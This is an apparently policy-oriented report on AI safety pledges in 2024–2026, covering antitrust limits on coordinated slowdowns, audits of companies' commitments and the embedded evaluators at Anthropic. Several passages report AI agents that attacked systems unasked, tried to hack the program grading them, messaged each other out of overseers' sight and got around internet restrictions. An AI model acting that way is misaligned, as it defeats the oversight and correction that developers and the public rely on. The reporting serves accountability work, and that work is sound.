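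The first legal challenge came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the part of SpaceX that was xAI) and Google on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the essay, and that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either.

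The plaintiffs will have to show that these public replies amounted to an agreement. The Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove one. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the other leaders as endorsing "variations" of the proposal, which suggests that they did not settle on one plan. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

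The plaintiffs in the lawsuit also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that company employees signed in July, as evidence that the coordination began earlier. American law generally protects people who jointly ask the government to act, even if they are competitors, so the signatories probably have a good defence. But a court may one day read the emails of advocates who organise a letter or a private meeting, so it would be sensible to have a competition lawyer check the agenda and to keep discussions away from prices, customers and release dates.

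Congress has considered a narrower exemption than the one Amodei requested. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies warn each other about systems escaping human control, cyberattacks, biological dangers, and Chinese firms trying to steal their data. As reported, the exemption would not cover a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* says a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) describes only an attempt to add it.

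By mid-November 2026 there was still no antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown, and lawyers were debating whether the agencies should issue guidance. The FTC had opened an investigation of several AI companies, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. No American competition authority had publicly accused the companies of colluding to slow down.

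### Comparing the routes

Company leaders who want to make matching promises have five main routes.

| Route | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel unilateral pledges | Each company adopts a similar policy by its own decision | Any company can change its policy, and "if you do" begins to look like an agreement |
| Independent standards body | Companies and outsiders agree on tests and safeguards | Members can write standards that exclude competitors |
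| Frontier Model Forum | Members share threat information and recommend practices | The recommendations bind nobody |
| Advance guidance from regulators | Companies learn whether officials would challenge a particular plan | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Statutory exemption | Companies can make the agreements that the statute covers | Congress has to pass it |

Parallel pledges, which each company makes on its own, are the quickest route. Embedded evaluators suit this route well because, as Holland & Knight note, a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone. Rivals can see the promise and copy it. To keep such pledges independent, each company should be able to explain why the policy would make sense for it acting alone, and advocates should avoid carrying private assurances between executives. This limits what an advocate can tell one executive about rivals'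 positions. An advocate can fairly safely tell Altman that Amodei supports outside testing, but not how long Amodei would delay his next model.

A standards body can do more of the detailed work. Altman told OpenAI's staff that creating the body planned with Anthropic and Google should not depend on the US government taking the lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Such a body could publish a test for dangerous cyberattack skills and the safeguards a model needs if the test finds them. Each company would then decide whether to adopt the standard. The standard might slow development considerably even if it set no limit on speed, because some companies would take months to meet it. Smaller companies and outside scientists need real votes, both for fairness and because their participation would help if the standard were challenged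 in court.

The Frontier Model Forum already has the right members for some purposes. In 2025 they were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The Forum funds independent research through an AI Safety Fund, and that year its members agreed to share information about threats, though Felstead found very few public details about how this works. He thinks direct dealings between companies allow deeper cooperation and binding promises. The Forum would still be a sensible place to draft a common procedure for reporting dangerous incidents, but a poor place to negotiate a slowdown, because having a nonprofit host does not make a meeting of competitors lawful.

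Regulators can reduce the uncertainty without Congress by issuing guidance. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to cause harm. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so Felstead thinks he might be open to new ones. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials respond to a specific proposal. According to Mondaq, courts may find official guidance persuasive, but it cannot create an exemption. Amodei's "narrow waiver" from the government therefore could not fully protect the companies unless Congress acted.

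An exemption would give companies the most certainty but would be the hardest to get. Felstead proposes amending the research statute to permit limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a public, temporary process that is open to review. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several doubted that Congress would write a good one, and one recalled industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

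An invitation from the White House does not exempt a joint pledge from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies defended a scheme to support prices by saying that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant immunity without authority from Congress. The companies that signed the voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 probably face little antitrust risk, since they promised internal controls and audits and did not agree to produce less. If a president asked them to agree on a slower pace of development, they would still want a law authorizing the agreement.

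### Is competition law a barrier or an excuse?

Whether competition law is a good reason for inaction depends on what an executive says it prevents. It can't explain why a company has not taken steps it could take alone, such as admitting evaluators or publishing how much of its research its models carry out. It is also a weak reason for refusing to share safety research. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

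Competition law is a real barrier to a joint limit on the speed of development. The leading companies would be promising each other to release less than they otherwise would, which is what the Sherman Act targets, and they have already seen how quickly customers will sue. This barrier may also be why Anthropic and OpenAI sounded as if they disagreed, since Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, while Amodei also wanted companies to be able to discuss limits on development.

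Critics of the exemption suspect another motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would protect them from newer ones. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules behind a waiver. These objections are strongest if the leading companies also help write costly rules for everyone else, the combination that alarmed Ferguson. But a slowdown that applied only to the most advanced companies would give Cohere a chance to catch up.

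The companies' conduct is better evidence than their motives. Woodward said that nobody had requested a meeting, which weakens any company's claim that the law kept it from acting, though he said this only five days after Amodei's essay. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This was the form of permission that officials were least likely to grant.

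A company that wanted to know whether the Justice Department would challenge a conditional pledge under antitrust law could send it a one-page draft and request a business review. No frontier company is publicly known to have done this, though a request could be pending privately. If a chief executive says his lawyers won't let him coordinate with rivals, advocates can ask him to submit a draft by a particular date and publish the reply.

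## Checking whether companies kept their commitments

Governments collected the best-known pledges on AI safety but left most of the checking to academics, campaigners and journalists. These outsiders worked mainly from documents the companies chose to publish, which limited what they could find out.

### How to audit a pledge

The auditor starts by splitting the promise into items that a stranger could mark as met or not met. For example, a stranger could mark "people outside the company tested this model before its release", but "We test our models responsibly" is too vague. Using the company's own wording for the items is safest, because the company can't then complain that the auditor invented a harder promise.

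For each item, the auditor decides in advance what evidence will count and as of what date. The date matters because companies rewrite their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, five of them from 2026. A finding that Anthropic "followed its policy" is therefore unclear unless the auditor says which version.

Commitments are hardest to score when the company has published nothing about them. If a company promised to publish a report and hasn't, it has not kept its promise, and the auditor should label the commitment "not done". But a company that promised to guard against theft by its own staff may have done so without announcing it, so the auditor should label that commitment "not disclosed".

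An auditor can distinguish failures from missing evidence by giving a lower and an upper score. The lower score counts only the items that the evidence shows the company met, and the upper score adds those with no evidence either way. Suppose an auditor checks 20 items and finds that a company met 12, failed 3 and disclosed nothing about 5. The company met between 60 and 85 percent of the items, and it could narrow that range by publishing more.

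Some items are too vague for anyone to fail, and others don't apply to the company being audited. The auditor should leave both kinds out of the total and list them separately.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI never did.

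The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items, which they drew from the White House text of the eight promises. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole group settled their disagreements.

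The two scorers agreed on 76 percent of the items. Because about half of the final scores were positive, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The results therefore depend a fair amount on the scorers' judgement.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
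| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publicly report what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| Research AI's risks to society | 55% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

On average, the companies met 53 percent of the 30 items. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 items or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum members may have taken the promises more seriously, or they may have had more to report and more staff to report it.

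Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because their text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, while their table gives it full marks. Either average is the lowest for any promise. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about security, since describing their defences might help a thief. But for each of the three items under this promise, at least one company had published something.

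A zero in the study can mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing, so the average of 53 percent is close to the lower score described above. The scoring was generous in other ways. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The labelling promise covers four of the 30 items, so a company could gain 13 percentage points this way. Meta got credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

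Wang and colleagues also counted every item equally. Only three items concern the protection of model weights, so a company could leave its weights completely unprotected and still score 90 percent. Counting each of the eight promises equally instead lowers the average score from 53 to 49 percent.

The companies sometimes judged themselves more leniently than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but they gave credit only for sharing something that was not already public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on sharing with governments, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

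The study does not show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway because it helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did for each promise and what they would not have done otherwise. Anthropic already had a web page showing what it had done for each commitment, which made an auditor's work easier even where the auditor disagreed.

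### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

Companies made the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Unlike the White House text, these commitments required signatories to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 original signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined three days before the Paris summit.

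In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would keep risks below them. If they could not do so, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, to be open about it, and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can set them high to avoid ever having to stop.

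METR kept a list of the frameworks. The table combines its counts from March and December 2025 with the companies' publication dates.

| Result | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published only a draft by the deadline and a finished version later | xAI |
| Published late | Nvidia |
| Published a related document that METR did not count | IBM, Samsung |
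| Published nothing by December 2025 | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still did not list Nvidia in mid-March 2025, but its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks that month. METR still counted twelve in December, ten months after the deadline. IBM had summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

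*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that most of the companies that failed to do so were not Chinese. Inflection has a better excuse than the others because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, so an auditor might reasonably mark it "not applicable".

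A company could meet the deadline with a poor document. The week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise, and it gave no company a grade above B-. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short, although Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft.

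Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more worried that the commitments were often too vague to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. Publishing a framework therefore met the Seoul deadline but did not make a company's other Seoul commitments much easier to check.

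Companies could partly fix this by paying an independent firm to check whether they follow their own frameworks. A reviewer with access to internal records can often tell whether a company did something it has not disclosed. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025.

More recent grades cover the companies' general safety practices rather than the Seoul promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) placed Anthropic first and Mistral last. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had not signed in Seoul, all failed. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

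### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the letter to Hassabis

Google had a framework well before the deadline, so its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test. It released the model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April a Google executive said that the release was "experimental", that safety tests had already taken place, and that a report would follow once the model went into full production. But Google had already made the model available to all its free users. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the missing report two weeks after the release.

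According to TIME, Google published a model card, its usual document for safety results, 22 days after the release, but the card had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google added details of specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, it told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had received the model only after its release.

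The table shows Google's scores on five items from the Seoul text at three dates. The scores are judgements, and Google would probably dispute some of them.

| What Google promised | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Met | Met | Met |
| Assess the model's risks before deploying it | Not disclosed | Claimed but not confirmed | Claimed but not confirmed |
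| Be open about how it assessed them | Not done | Met | Met |
| Explain how governments and other outsiders were involved | Not done | Partly met | Met |
| Consider outsiders' test results "as appropriate" | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Lower and upper score | 25–50% | 63–88% | 75–100% |

The totals leave out the vague item, count a partly met item as half, and treat an unconfirmed claim the same as no claim. A stricter auditor might lower the August total because Google named its testers to a journalist instead of in its own report.

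Google's score improves with time because the Seoul text set a deadline for frameworks but none for reports on individual models. If the auditor required the information on the day of release, the score would stay at 25 to 50 percent. People who think Google broke its promise can therefore agree on all the facts with people who think it was merely slow, and disagree only about when the reports were due.

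Sixty British parliamentarians published a letter to Demis Hassabis on 29 August 2025, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over the delay. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each release which governments and outside groups tested the model and when. The campaign group PauseAI UK had organised the letter by having volunteers email their representatives. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

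These requests would close most of the gaps in the table. An agreed meaning of "deployed" and a timeline would give an auditor a date to check. The testing dates would also have shown that the AI Security Institute received the model after the public did.

Google denied the accusation. A spokesperson told journalists, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." The company added that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the institute and other outside testers. Its reply did not address the delay or the timing of the institute's access. Google appeared to publish a longer report in late June, according to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

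The British government, which had helped collect the promise, did not say whether Google had kept it in this case. When a member of parliament asked for its assessment of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed Google's recent framework (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

Some people who worry about AI risk thought the criticism was misdirected. They argued that much of the danger arises while a company uses a model internally, so a report at public release comes at the wrong time. Their argument is a good reason to write better commitments in future, but Google had promised to assess its models before deployment and to be open about it.

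Other companies also had gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after the launch, and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". When the parliamentarians wrote, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. The director of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. That choice made sense for a British campaign, but it meant the company with the worst record did not get the most attention.

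### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

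Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's share never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

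In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the same promise OpenAI had made earlier, but the new wording covered many more kinds of work. OpenAI could now count computing used for filters that stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers, which any company selling a chatbot would need anyway.

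Even the original promise is hard to audit because it's unclear which total it refers to. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then had to give the work 20 units by July 2027, or five a year if spread evenly. If its total supply later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be 2 percent of the new total. A reported share of 1 to 2 percent could therefore mean that OpenAI delivered most of what it promised or hardly any of it, depending on which total the sources meant.

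The refused requests and the disbanded team are stronger evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because both show the company withholding support it had promised for the team's work. A defender of OpenAI could reply that, strictly, the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how many chip-hours the team used and how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

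### What made failures visible

Commitments worked best when they had deadlines. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published frameworks within about a week of the Paris summit, which was the deadline, and anyone could see which signatories had missed it. The White House promises had no deadlines, so it was impossible to say when a company had failed to keep them.

Public trackers let outsiders compare companies without reading hundreds of pages. A campaigner who wants to criticise Mistral can point to METR's list instead of explaining what a safety framework is. Wang and colleagues cite research on an index that has graded telecoms and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Interviews with companies and civil society groups suggested that the index gave campaigners simple, newsworthy facts. But a list of published documents gives companies credit just for having one, so trackers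 also need to grade the contents.

Commitments are also easier to check when named people are responsible for them. OpenAI's failure to keep its 20 percent promise became news largely because two well-known researchers had led the team and both left. If OpenAI had spread the computing power across anonymous projects, fewer outsiders would have noticed that it was missing. Anthropic's framework has a "Responsible Scaling Officer" oversee compliance, so a journalist or director knows whom to ask. The Seoul signatories promised to assign responsibilities but did not have to publish anyone's name.

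None of this did the companies much harm. Google received bad publicity for a few weeks. Mistral had published no framework ten months after the deadline, and no government is known to have punished it. Exposure probably matters more to a company that markets itself as careful, because rivals with worse reputations have less to lose.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned part of the Seoul promise into law. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any significant changes to it within 30 days. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each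 violation.

Under this law, Google could not have waited a month to publish its assessment of a new frontier model. It might still have argued that the release was "experimental", because the law does not count a release whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That argument would be weak for a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and a court could rule on it.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which calls for a safety framework and a report to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on sale. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still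 obey the law. Models already on sale when the rules began, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

The two laws differ most in the size of their penalties. A $1 million penalty is tiny for a company that earns billions. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion is about $10.5 billion. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to draw the maximum fine, but even a small fraction of it would cost a company more than bad publicity would.

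Making commitments legally enforceable can also lead companies to promise less. SB 53 lets each company write most of its own framework and then requires the company to follow it. The attorney general can enforce a strict threshold but not a statement such as "we will consider appropriate measures." Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, though it gave other reasons. Legislators who build on voluntary frameworks therefore need to set minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain, or the most careful companies will face the greatest legal risk.

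### Do voluntary pledges lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of the Seoul commitments expected laws to follow. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The law professor Gillian Hadfield called them a step towards "tangible and effective regulation", and Bengio said governments would obviously have to add other measures. The companies that made the White House commitments presented them as temporary, to last until regulation covered the same issues.

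They argue that pledges give legislators wording that companies have already tried. A company that already publishes a framework will find a law requiring one fairly easy to comply with, and may even want the law so that a rival like Mistral has to do the same work. SB 53 and the EU code support this view, since both rely on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing voluntarily.

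Opponents of voluntary pledges think they give politicians an excuse to put off legislation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators who start from the companies' own frameworks also let the companies write the first draft of the rules. In Britain, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He became the minister responsible, but by early 2025 his government had delayed its plans for a law, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration. The director of PauseAI UK concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

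The pledges did not necessarily cause Britain's delay. The leading companies made much the same promises everywhere, yet the EU and California passed binding rules while Britain and the US Congress did not. The EU had proposed its AI law in 2021, before any of these pledges existed. Local politics seems a better explanation than the pledges for why only some governments legislated. The pledges have clearly influenced what the laws require, but there is little evidence that they sped up or delayed legislation.

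The American record is the opponents' best evidence. The companies made promises meant to last until regulation arrived. More than three years later, Congress had passed no equivalent law, and the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. An advocate negotiating the next pledge could ask each signatory to add a sentence supporting a law that would require the same thing of every frontier company. If a company signs but refuses to add the sentence, legislators will know not to wait for its support.

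## The 2026 pledges to slow development: from statements to action

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its models were speeding up its own research, and called for an option to slow development. By December its chief executive had published two essays on pacing, OpenAI had paused some of its training more than once, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model. Some of these actions followed from the leaders' statements, and others probably would have happened without them.

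### Three plans for outside testing

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published in June, proposed that the US government treat frontier models much as it treats aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block any model it found unacceptably dangerous. None of these rules limited how fast a company could develop AI. Amodei thought stricter measures might be necessary once AI resembled nuclear material more than aircraft, but he advised against adopting them too early.

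Altman and Hassabis published their plans within about five weeks of Amodei's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but disagreed about who should be in charge. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition for selling a model. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, to certify both countries and companies.

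Altman and Musk praised Hassabis's plan, which was easy to do because a proposal for a regulator does not bind anyone until a government adopts it.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pauses

In the July incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack computer systems without being asked, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to exchange messages on a shared board for months, and that OpenAI noticed this only after the break-in.

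In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Sanders said that Anthropic and Meta had reviewed their records and found that their models had escaped control too. He also quoted each company's earlier promise to stop in some circumstances. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI had promised to halt development at its own critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Anthropic had already replaced its promise with a weaker one in February.

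OpenAI's promise was tested that month, when the company invoked the critical threshold for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra and locked the model down. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September. Because OpenAI judges its own safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether a few weeks of work made the model safe or OpenAI just wanted to launch it.

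Some researchers thought a company should stop even if its rivals did not. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger was already so great that continuing made no sense for any of them. He added that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. His argument resembles the high-risk case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where pacing is the only equilibrium. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure of his position than he had been two weeks earlier.

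### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which worried him because he thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be capable enough to take over the entire internet.

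He thought a slowdown would have been of little use in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so an extra year or two to study them would be valuable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access close to that of employees. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models.
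2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions. The evaluators would make a slowdown easier to verify but would not cause one. The second step would limit the speed of development, and Anthropic did not promise to take it alone.

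Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, thought that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A company that would otherwise have sped up tenfold could therefore double its speed and still claim to be pacing. Outsiders could not check that claim without knowing how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

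### How the other leaders replied

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He committed to a specific action but set no deadline.

Musk agreed that development needed to slow down, and Hassabis publicly supported the essay, but neither was reported to have promised that his company would take any specific action.

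ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta did delay the model without waiting for other companies. But a company that acts alone can end its delay whenever it chooses, and its rivals learn little about what it will do next time.

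Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came at a "real competitive cost". Altman had agreed to pace development less than two weeks earlier, but news reports gave more immediate causes for the pause and disagreed about which one mattered. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor.

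### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the leaders as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Pichai's signature meant more than Hassabis's would have, because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind.

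The companies promised to monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. They also promised to give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work, to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and to have a board committee oversee the arrangements.

The companies made this commitment jointly, but they did not agree to slow down. The text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Zuckerberg's position two weeks earlier. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

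The accord also requires less of the companies than Amodei's first step does. A company could satisfy it by hiring an accounting firm to review its paperwork once a year, whereas an embedded evaluator is there every day and can notice problems nobody has written up. The companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, so as of early December it was too soon to say whether they would keep that promise.

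### METR's six people inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

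The restriction on architecture could matter a great deal, because an evaluator who can't see a model's design may be unable to tell how much of its reasoning is hidden. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep the design private, since a rival could copy it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators.

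| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for one narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

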